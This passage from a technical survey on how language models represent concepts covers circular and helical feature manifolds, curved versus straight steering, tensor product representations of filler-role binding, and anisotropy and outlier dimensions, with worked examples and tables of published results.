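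At the output layer, Park and colleagues' theorems supply many of the missing conditions. At other layers, the implications are as follows.

| If this sense holds | Does this one follow? | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Subspace: yes, when only one feature changes | None |
| Additive | Decodability: exactly, if the feature's vector is not a weighted sum of the others; approximately, if interference is small | Three features at 120 degrees |
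| Subspace | Additive: if every feature is on or off and has a constant offset in all combinations | h = (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₂z₃), where only z₁ has a constant offset |
| Subspace | Decodability: if the offset is constant and is not a weighted sum of the changes that other concepts cause | "Roi" and "queen" at the same point |
| Decodability | Subspace and additive: if d features are exactly readable with linearly independent probe vectors | h = (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂) |
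| Additive or subspace | Intervention: if later layers respond in proportion to the feature's vector, and only in the target concept | A feature that later layers ignore |
| Decodability | Intervention: only if some vector also meets the condition in the row above; it need not be the probe vector | The faint copy that nothing uses |
| Intervention | Any of the others: only if the model itself writes the concept into the activation in the required form | Language stored only at the first token |

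## Circles, curves and local linearity

Each feature in those counterexamples is a single number. Days of the week are harder to place on a number line because they form a cycle, with Monday following Sunday. Language models seem to arrange the values of such concepts along curves. A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space whose points correspond to the values of one concept. Near any point, a smooth curve is almost straight, and its tangent is the line that fits it best there. A surface has a tangent plane, and the general term for both is tangent space. One number is enough to locate a point on a circle, but the circle itself spans two dimensions of activation space.

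### The week as seven points on a circle

Suppose a model places the days of the week in order around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, with neighbouring days 51.4 degrees apart. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Friday, Saturday and Sunday are the reflections of Thursday, Wednesday and Tuesday across the horizontal axis.

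A day at angle θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). The probe vector (1, 0) gives cos θ, which is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. Any other probe vector gives a shifted or scaled cosine of θ, never θ itself. If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the best linear fit to those numbers explains only 66% of the variance. It gives Monday 2.0, which is higher than Tuesday's 0.8 and Wednesday's 1.2. But a probe can still pick out any single day. For instance, Thursday's vector gives 1 for Thursday, 0.62 for Wednesday and Friday, and negative numbers for the rest.

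The coordinates also show that "next day" is far from a constant offset. The Monday-to-Tuesday step has a cosine of 0.62 with the Tuesday-to-Wednesday step and −0.90 with the Thursday-to-Friday step. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday turns it back towards Wednesday. The seven steps add up to zero, so a difference of means for "next day" would be the zero vector.

Yet "next day" is a linear map. The rotation

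(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y)

takes every day to the one after it, and seven rotations lead back to the start. The relation is linear in the sense of the affine maps that Hernandez and colleagues fitted, but not in the sense of a shared offset.

### How far a direction follows a curve

At Monday, the tangent points in the direction (0, 1). The distance along the circle from one day to the next is 2π/7, or 0.898. If we move that far along the tangent instead, we end up at (1, 0.898), which is 0.39 from Tuesday. This point is 1.34 from the centre, at an angle of only 41.9 degrees. However far we continue in this direction, the angle stays below 90 degrees, so we never reach Wednesday, which is at 102.9 degrees.

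Shorter steps are more accurate. The curvature κ of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, and after a short step of length s, the tangent misses the curve by about κs²/2. If we can accept an error of δ, the direction is therefore usable for a distance of about

s = √(2δ/κ).

A curved representation is locally linear over the range where a straight line approximates it within an acceptable error. Quartering the curvature doubles this range. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1 and the acceptable error is 0.1, the range is 0.45, or half a day. If the same circle held the 365 dates of the year, the range would be 26 days. So a steering vector can work well for small changes to a concept and fail for large ones, and an experiment that varies a concept only slightly may not reveal that its representation is curved.

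Another measure of curvature is the distance along the curve between two points divided by the straight-line distance between them. This ratio is 1.03 for Monday and Tuesday, and 1.38 for Monday and Thursday.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such shapes in language models. They first had to define when a multidimensional feature is more than a collection of simpler ones. In their definition, a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that meet at least one of these conditions:

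- The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
- The parts are never active together, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog.

Otherwise the feature is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because, however we rotate it, one coordinate determines the other up to its sign. Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. To measure independence, they took the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. To measure the other condition, they found the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line.

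To find candidates, they grouped the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility out of 1,000 groups. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

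They then asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 did no better than guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. To test whether the other two models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation's five leading principal components to a circle. They then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. It usually worked better than replacing all five components, which suggests that the circle contains most of the information about the day that the models use.

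Edits using the circle from the sparse autoencoder also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, they put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 2.01 logits, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted to the task. Applying the same two circles to layer 6 gave a lead of 2.32 for the autoencoder's circle and almost no effect for the fitted one. This is good evidence that the autoencoder had found something the model uses in more than one layer, not just a pattern in the task's prompts.

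### A helix for numbers

Numbers seem to combine circles with a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …),

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a fitted matrix C. With only one period, the numbers would form a helix, a spiral that climbs as it turns. In the full model, going from 37 to 47 moves along the line and a tenth of the way round the circle with period 100, but returns to the same point on the other three circles.

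To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activation for the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number, and measured how far the logit of the new answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for the same number of principal components, and 3.09 for a polynomial in the first number. The helix did worse than the principal components on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably isn't the whole representation.

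The circles help with addition because adding two numbers means adding their angles. The rule is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

This is a linear function of the coordinates for α when β is fixed, as with "next day", but when both numbers vary it multiplies their coordinates together, which no linear map can do. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in GPT-J bring both helices to the last token, and MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum.

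Similar periodic patterns appear in newer models, including Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. But *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a pattern can be useless to a linear probe. The paper compares a transformer with an LSTM, an older recurrent design, trained on the same text. Both had strong patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes for a number's last digit scored 85 on the transformer. They stayed at chance on the LSTM, even though its pattern with period 10 was stronger. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit differed so much that the ten groups overlapped. Even the frequencies of numbers in the training text have the same periods, so finding these periods in a model isn't evidence that it can do arithmetic.

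### Why distances along a curve can be meaningful

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) propose a theory of how a manifold's shape relates to its concept. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. A cyclical concept must then form a loop, and a timeline must form an open curve.

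They also assume that the cosine between the directions for two nearby values is a function g of the squared distance d² between the values, and that it falls as the distance grows. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. For small d, this is about −2g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. A small step of d in the concept therefore corresponds to a step of about √(−2g′(0)) · d in activation space. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem, that the length of any path along the manifold is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path in the concept. In the week example, this factor is 0.898 per day.

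The dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models fit this prediction well. Distances along the loop correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Twentieth-century years in GPT-2 were in the right order, but recent years were too far apart. The correlation reached 0.99 when Modell and colleagues measured distance on the scale log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release. Since they chose this scale after the plain one had failed, the second fit is weaker evidence for the theory.

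They also plotted Mistral's days and months in three dimensions and found that the circles bend up and down in the third, possibly because extra dimensions let the next layer compute more functions of the day or month with a linear map. On a flat circle, for example, no line can separate Monday and Thursday from the other five days. But if we add two coordinates each for waves that repeat twice and three times a week, a linear function of all six coordinates can assign the days any values, including the numbers from 0 to 6.

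### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives a detailed example of a model using these extra dimensions. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict when a line will end, although it receives only tokens and not the layout. A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. When the researchers replaced only the part of the activation in these six dimensions with that of another count, the model changed where it broke the line.

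One of the two reasons Gurnee and colleagues give for the curve is resolution. If 150 counts were spaced along a single ray, either neighbouring counts would be too close to distinguish or the largest would need a very long vector. A curve can keep the counts apart using vectors of similar length.

The other reason is that the model can rotate a curve. To detect that a line is nearly full, it has to compare the character count with the line's width, which it stores on a similar curve. An attention head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the inner product of the count and width vectors largest when only a few characters remain. If each were stored in a single dimension, the inner product would just multiply the two numbers and would not peak there.

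Fitting so many points into six dimensions makes distant counts interfere slightly. The cosine between the vectors for two counts falls below zero as the difference between the counts grows, then rises above zero again.

Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces with only moderate curvature, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits on the line from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicts line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. A concept's representation can therefore be strongly curved in one layer and close to linear in another.

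### Steering along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, steering along the curve should work better than adding a fixed vector. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this by mapping activations to a space whose coordinates include products of the original entries. The method computes the difference of means in that space, moves activations in a straight line along it, and maps the result back, which produces a curved path in the original space.

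On artificial data spread over part of a sphere, the two methods performed similarly at low curvature, but at high curvature straight steering pushed points far from the data. The results for language models are less clear. The first four rows below give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the trait. The last four give the increase in another model's score for the trait, out of 100.

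| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
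| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering did better than straight steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons and worse in 5, so the paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms" is too strong. The two models tested are also small.

Raval and colleagues' direct evidence of curvature is also flawed. They compressed the activations with neural networks and divided the distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance. But they measured the straight-line distance between the compressed codes, whose units can differ from those of the activations. If decompression doubled every length, the ratio would be 2 even for flat data.

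Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight paths that start and end at the same points, which makes their comparison cleaner. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each answer to questions about days, months, letters and ages, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points between two averages, either along the curve or along the straight line.

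Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. This may be because the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 of the circle's radius from the centre, so even the day in the right direction gets a weak signal.

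Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the model's output probabilities deviated from those it produces without intervention. On the days task, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across the four tasks, the deviation averaged 2.8 times as large along the straight line. They then searched for activations that would make the output change naturally from one answer to the next. These activations followed the curve more closely than a straight line does, although they followed it much less closely for ages than for the other concepts.

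Changing Monday to Thursday doesn't require the curve, since the straight path ends at the same activation. The curve matters for intermediate values or for stopping partway. All four tasks also have single-token answers that name the concept's value. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether concepts such as refusal or sycophancy have a geometry that researchers could follow in the same way.

Concepts that earlier probes read along a single direction can also be represented along a curve. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, re-examined how Llama 2-7b represents the release years of songs, films and books. The year is linearly readable, but so are many other functions of it, such as its decade, and together they trace a curve through several dimensions. Modell could influence which release year the model gave by adding vectors that follow this curve.

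### One direction or a ray for every value

These results refute the claim that every concept has a single direction. Engels and colleagues explicitly question this part of the hypothesis but keep the claim that activations are sums of features. They call their circles linear because each lies in a small linear subspace, and nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) go further and describe curved features as structure outside the hypothesis.

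Olah argued in Anthropic's July 2024 update that such features can still be linear in the mathematical sense, because each point on the manifold defines a ray from the origin that can be scaled and added like any other feature vector. A probe for Thursday, or a vector that promotes it, uses a single ray, so evidence from probes and steering remains relevant. The feature is then like an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, none more fundamental than the others.

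When the days of the week lie on a circle, adding five times Thursday's vector to any day gives a vector within 12 degrees of Thursday's. So one fixed vector can turn every day into Thursday, although no fixed vector can move every day forward by one.

Olah's reading also restricts the shape of a manifold. Different values must lie at different angles, so a model can't store 40 as a vector twice as long as the one for 20. The circles Engels and colleagues found seem to meet this condition. The strongest component of their day and month features was an intensity that changed the circle's radius, so the whole shape is more like a cone. When they moved Mistral's activation inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

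Olah suggested testing whether the days of the week form one continuous feature or seven separate ones by checking whether the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral. Putting "very early on" before a day shifted the day's activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" shifted it towards the next. This favours a continuous feature, although ordinary mentions of the days still form seven separate clusters.

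Addition can fail even when each curve looks orderly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how models represent the mean and spread of a distribution, and reports that adding the shift along the curve for the mean to the shift along the curve for the spread does not give the activation for both changes together. This contradicts composition as addition if mean and spread are separate features, but not if they are two coordinates of one irreducible feature, because the additive sense does not restrict the shape of a single feature in this way.

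Bhalla and colleagues make the additive version precise by treating an activation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold. The usual hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. A sparse autoencoder can represent a curved manifold by using a different dictionary vector for each section, but there are many equally good ways to divide the manifold. This could explain why two autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different vectors, and why steering with a single vector can push an activation off the manifold.

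It is still unclear how common curved features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and didn't know whether their method had missed others. Bhalla and colleagues have since found curves for age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B, but they chose concepts whose values they already knew how to arrange. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) found a mixture of circles, lines and separate clusters even among time-related concepts.

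## Tensor products as an alternative to plain addition

Curved features still enter the activation by addition. Addition is enough for an unordered set of features, but the meaning of a sentence also depends on which word plays which part. Suppose "dog" has the vector (2, 1) and "man" has the vector (1, 3). Addition gives the same result in any order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both become (3, 4) plus the vector for "bites". Adding vectors for the grammatical positions doesn't help, because both sentences still contain the same sum, dog + subject + man + object.

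A network has to tie each item to its place, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem. The same problem arises in distinguishing 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P".

### Binding fillers to roles

In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor product representation. It combines the vector of each item (the filler) with a vector for the item's place in the structure (the role), and adds up the results:

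h = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ.

The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. Let the role vectors be (1, 0) for the subject and (1, 1) for the object. We can leave out the verb because it contributes the same amount to both sentences.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| dog ⊗ subject | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| man ⊗ object | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| "Dog bites man" (sum) | (3, 1) | (4, 3) |
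| man ⊗ subject | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| dog ⊗ object | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| "Man bites dog" (sum) | (3, 2) | (4, 1) |

The two sentences now have different representations. To find the subject, we need an unbinding vector, whose inner product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with every other role. In this example, that vector is (1, −1). Its inner products with the two rows for "dog bites man" are 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which form (2, 1), the vector for "dog". For "man bites dog", they are 1 and 3, which form the vector for "man". The unbinding vector for the object is (0, 1).

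Using the subject's own role vector, (1, 0), would return (3, 4), a mixture of both words. So reading and writing can require different vectors here too. Zhang and McCoy (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that exact unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

### Size and compression

The tensor product of a filler vector and a role vector has as many entries as the filler's dimensions multiplied by the role's. If both have 4,096 dimensions, the product has about 16.8 million entries, but the activation holds only 4,096. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe much of the literature on related schemes as a "bag of tricks" for getting around this size problem.

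The usual way to compress the table is with a linear map. For example, circular convolution turns (a, b) and (c, d) into (ac + bd, ad + bc), whose entries are sums of entries in the table. After compression, the fillers can generally be recovered only approximately. Two numbers can't encode two arbitrary two-dimensional fillers, but they may be enough to pick the right words from a known list.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, allow any linear map W and a constant b:

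h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

They point out that all the major compressed schemes are special cases of this formula. A network that fits it could therefore be using any of them.

Wattenberg and Viégas also discuss a simpler scheme, which gives each place in an ordered pair its own matrix and represents the pair as Ax + By. Tensor products are closely related to this scheme, because for a fixed role r, W(f ⊗ r) is a linear function of f and so equals A_r f for some matrix A_r. Similarly, an attention head that attends to the subject multiplies the subject's vector by the head's own matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

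### What is linear about it

The representation is a sum of products, one for each filler-role pair. Each product is linear in the filler when the role is fixed, so doubling the filler's vector doubles the product, and binding the sum of two fillers to a role gives the sum of their products. It is also linear in the role when the filler is fixed. But it is not linear in the two together. Doubling both vectors quadruples the product, and (dog + man) ⊗ (subject + object) expands into four products that bind each word to both roles.

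How the four senses fare depends on what we count as a concept.

- **Additive sense:** With a fixed set of roles, W(dog ⊗ subject) is just a vector. If we count "dog as subject" as a feature, the activation is an ordinary sum, with one feature for each filler-role pair. If the features are "dog" and "subject" separately, the additive sense fails.
- **Subspace sense:** Changing the subject from "dog" to "man" always adds W((man − dog) ⊗ subject). Making the same change to the object adds a different vector. In the example, the two offsets have a cosine of 0.71, and it would be 0 if the roles were orthogonal. Moving a word from object to subject adds W(f ⊗ (subject − object)), which differs from word to word, so "being the subject" has no constant offset.
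- **Decodability sense:** Unbinding is linear, so a linear probe can read the filler of any role, provided that W keeps the pairs distinguishable. It can't read whether the subject and object are the same word. With two possible words, that is the same pattern as black and white in Othello.
- **Intervention sense:** If later layers respond to the pairs, adding the offset from "dog" to "man" changes the subject as intended when the subject is "dog". If it is "chef", the result is chef + man − dog, which is not the vector of any word in particular. Setting the subject to "man" therefore requires knowing what it is now.

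### What feature-finding methods would report

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a sum of vectors, so it would tend to find filler-role pairs rather than separate fillers and roles. Wattenberg and Viégas work out how many vectors there would be to find. If a model represents ordered pairs as x + Ay, and both items draw on the same m features, a good method will find 2m vectors: each feature vector v and an "echo", Av, which represents the same concept in the other position. With compressed tensor products, there could be as many as m² vectors, or 100 million for 10,000 features.

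Such a catalogue would list the same concept many times and still be incomplete. It could miss "inspiring architecture" because the combination is too rare, even if "inspiring" and "architecture" are each common enough to find. Wattenberg and Viégas see a possible sign of this in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, which has one feature for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general preposition feature.

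Echoes could also explain why the best vector for reading a concept is often a poor one for steering. If a layer adds A times the previous token's vector to each token, and v represents toxicity in the current token, then Av represents toxicity in the previous one. A toxicity probe trained only on the last token of each prompt might learn Av. But the model's next word may depend more on v, so effective steering would need some combination of the two. Wattenberg and Viégas present all this as conjecture, and suggest testing it by looking for a single linear map that pairs up many of the apparently redundant features in a dictionary.

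Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, report evidence of this kind of shared structure in the Othello network. They trained a probe that has a vector for each square, a vector for each colour and a matrix that binds them, and could recover the ordinary linear probes directly from this probe's parameters. They suggest that the seemingly separate directions found by linear probes may be projections of a more structured representation.

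### Fitting a tensor product to a network

In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues tested the idea on a wide range of networks. Their method, DISCOVER (dissecting compositionality in vector representations), grew out of *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations* (2019), which approximated recurrent networks in a similar way. It has four steps:

1. Record the vectors that a trained network computes for many inputs, such as lists of letters that it has to reverse.
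2. Choose a role scheme, which assigns a role to each item in the input.
3. Train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to make the formula's output as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
4. On new inputs, replace the network's vectors with the formula's output, and count how often the rest of the network still produces a completely correct answer.

For lists of up to six letters, they compared five role schemes.

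| Role scheme | Role of M in "Q M Z C" | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | Third from the end | 6 |
| Bidirectional | One letter before it and two after | 21 |
| Wickelroles | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | Present, like every other letter | 1 |

They trained four kinds of network, including recurrent networks and transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists. The bidirectional scheme averaged at least 97.3% in all 12 combinations of network and task, and more than 99% in 11 of them. The result is substantial because 26 letters and 21 roles make only 546 pairs, while there are more than 300 million possible lists. Bag-of-words did poorly, as expected, because these tasks depend on order. It did much better when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, since their original order didn't matter.

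McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. They fitted the formula to the vector at the full stop that ends a list or sentence, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the words from that vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network reconstructed the words perfectly from the formula's vectors. For more complex sentences, it was more accurate with the formula's vectors than with the models' own. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reconstruction was 96% accurate from the formula's vectors and 71% accurate from the model's own.

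McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows the tensor product structure imperfectly and that the formula removes the noise. That is plausible, but the formula is also computed directly from every word and role, so its vector can contain information that the model's own vector has lost. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the two vectors are nearly the same.

### Editing one pair at a time

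A separate reconstruction network also can't show what the language model uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave GPT-OSS six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and grammar, and replaced its vectors for the variable part of the input at every layer. The best role scheme treated each token as storing itself and all earlier tokens. Each role combined the positions of two tokens, such as "subject noun, as stored at the verb". With these replacements, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

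They also edited single pairs. To move "polite" from the object to the subject, they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an object adjective and added the one for "polite" as a subject adjective, at every token that should contain it. An edit succeeded if the model answered as though the input had been different. Over 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. These are some examples:

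| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change one number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |

Editing only the vectors of the changed or moved token worked nearly as well for changing a word, but much less well for moving one. So information about structure seems to be spread over many tokens.

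The edits might have changed only a word's position in the sequence, not its grammatical role. To check, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences in which an adjective moves between the same two positions but between different roles. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth to eighth position attaches it to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move takes it from the object to a phrase describing the object. Edits designed for a given sentence worked at least 94% of the time. Edits designed for the other sentence in the pair usually failed, although their success rate reached 61% in one case with relative clauses. Grammatical role therefore matters, but word order may contribute in some cases.

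### One formula behind four methods

Zhang and McCoy used the same formula to explain why several interpretability methods work. They fitted it to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six tokens, and to three text-embedding models and three language models that read sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef". They then derived each method from the fitted vectors:

- **Analogies:** The difference between the sequences 2 5 7 and 2 1 7 is W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂), where r₂ is the role vector for second place. Everything else cancels, so the same difference separates 3 5 0 from 3 1 0.
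- **Linear probes:** To read one role, a probe approximately reverses W, applies the unbinding vector and compares the result with each filler. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single linear probe.
- **Sparse autoencoders:** One feature for each filler-role pair gives a dictionary that explained 96% of the variance on average.
- **Activation patching:** Replacing an activation with one from a sentence with a different subject amounts to adding the difference between two pairs. Patches built from the formula had almost exactly the same effects as real ones, with correlations above 0.999 in all three language models.

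In a trained recurrent network that reverses sequences, a trained probe identified the first token only 59% of the time, and the probe built from the formula was correct 57% of the time. Yet the network reversed nearly every sequence correctly when given the formula's vectors. The additive sense, with one feature per pair, therefore holds well enough in this network to reproduce its behaviour, even though linear decoding partly fails.

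The fit was less complete for the language models, where it explained 64% to 74% of the variance. These sentences differ in only three words, so each vector depends only on those words. The rest of the variance must therefore come from interactions between the words that a sum over pairs can't express, unless training failed to find the best fit.

### Whether a flexible role scheme can fit anything

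Researchers choose the roles themselves, so one objection is that a flexible enough scheme will fit any network. In the extreme case, a role such as "first letter of the list Q M Z C" would give every list its own vectors. That scheme would fail on new lists, so testing on new inputs rules it out. But less extreme schemes could still succeed just because they have more parameters.

The number of roles doesn't explain the results for letters, where 729 Wickelroles did worse than 21 bidirectional roles in every case. For lists of words in language models, a scheme that used the preceding word as the role had 301 roles and did worse than a bidirectional scheme with 12. The evidence from GPT-OSS is weaker, because the best scheme had more roles than its main rival in five of the six tasks. A good fit also doesn't show which roles a network uses. The bidirectional scheme will fit a network that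 uses left-to-right positions, because the scheme contains the same information.

A more serious problem is that the formula can fit well even if the network has no separate fillers and roles. If the filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers, and the role vectors at least as many as there are roles, W can give every pair an unrelated vector. A good fit then shows only that the representation is a sum of vectors, one for each pair. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which affects some of their fits. Their word lists used 300 nouns with 300-dimensional filler vectors, and 12 roles with 100-dimensional role vectors. The problem also affects Zhang and McCoy's derivations. Their sentences had 82 different words and three roles, while the filler vectors had at least 128 dimensions and the role vectors had four.

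McCoy and colleagues' best control withholds some pairs from the fit. For example, the training lists might never have C in third place. The formula then has to predict the vector for "C in third place" from C in other places and other letters in third place, which is possible only if the network builds its pairs systematically. Otherwise, the best strategy is to assign the n leftover items to the n leftover places at random, which succeeds with probability 1/n!. They checked this on artificial encoders. When the fit included every pair, the formula worked well even for an encoder that gave each pair a random, unrelated vector. When some pairs were withheld, it worked only for the encoder that used tensor products.

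Nearly all the trained networks passed. In Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, accuracy with five withheld pairs was between 86% and 90%, compared with 0.8% by chance. McCoy and colleagues used these pairs to tune the method, but results on separate pairs were also well above chance. GPT-OSS passed on every task except arithmetic.

For the three language models, though, success on the withheld pairs required a penalty that pushes the filler and role vectors to use fewer dimensions. Without the penalty, accuracy was 0%, so the fit had not found reusable fillers and roles even though it reproduced familiar pairs well. Accuracy on withheld pairs is therefore much better evidence for tensor products than the high approximation scores.

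Even this test can't distinguish a tensor product from a separate matrix for each role, because either would let a network reuse a filler in new places. The inputs also came from templates whose roles a person could list in advance. Ordinary text has no agreed list of roles, and McCoy and colleagues think extending the method to it will probably require learning the roles automatically.

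## Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

Much of the evidence for linear structure comes from cosines, distances and principal components. Anisotropy and outlier dimensions, two common properties of activations, can distort all three. Anisotropy is the tendency of activations to point in a narrow range of directions, even for unrelated texts. An outlier dimension is a single coordinate with far larger values than the others.

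### One large coordinate

Suppose activations have 1,000 coordinates. In 999 of them, the values are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The last coordinate is 100 for every text. For two unrelated texts, the products of the ordinary coordinates nearly cancel, so the inner product is about 100² = 10,000. The squared length of each vector is about 10,000 + 999, so the cosine is about

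10,000 / 10,999 ≈ 0.91.

Without the last coordinate, the cosine is about 0, give or take 0.03.

Anisotropy is usually measured by the average cosine between random pairs of activations, which is 0.91 in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026). The paper also divides the length of the average activation by the average length of the activations, which gives 0.95. Values near 1 on either measure mean that the activations share a strong common direction.

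Both measures fail to detect the problem if the last coordinate is 100 for half of the texts and −100 for the other half. The average cosine and the average activation are then both 0, but every pair has a cosine of about 0.91 or −0.91, and the last coordinate alone determines the sign.

According to *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), researchers usually call a coordinate an outlier if its values are consistently more than three or five standard deviations in size. A massive activation is a single, much larger value that appears at only a few tokens, whereas an outlier dimension is large for most tokens.

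### From narrow cones to massive activations

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A cosine similarity is therefore hard to interpret without this baseline. If the same word in two contexts has a cosine similarity of 0.95, context seems to have little effect when random words average 0, but a large effect when they average 0.99.

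A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) does this for four transformers and two older sets of word vectors. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in cosines the remaining coordinates explain after the three largest contributors are removed.

| Model | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three | Variation explained without the top three |
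|---|---|---|---|---|
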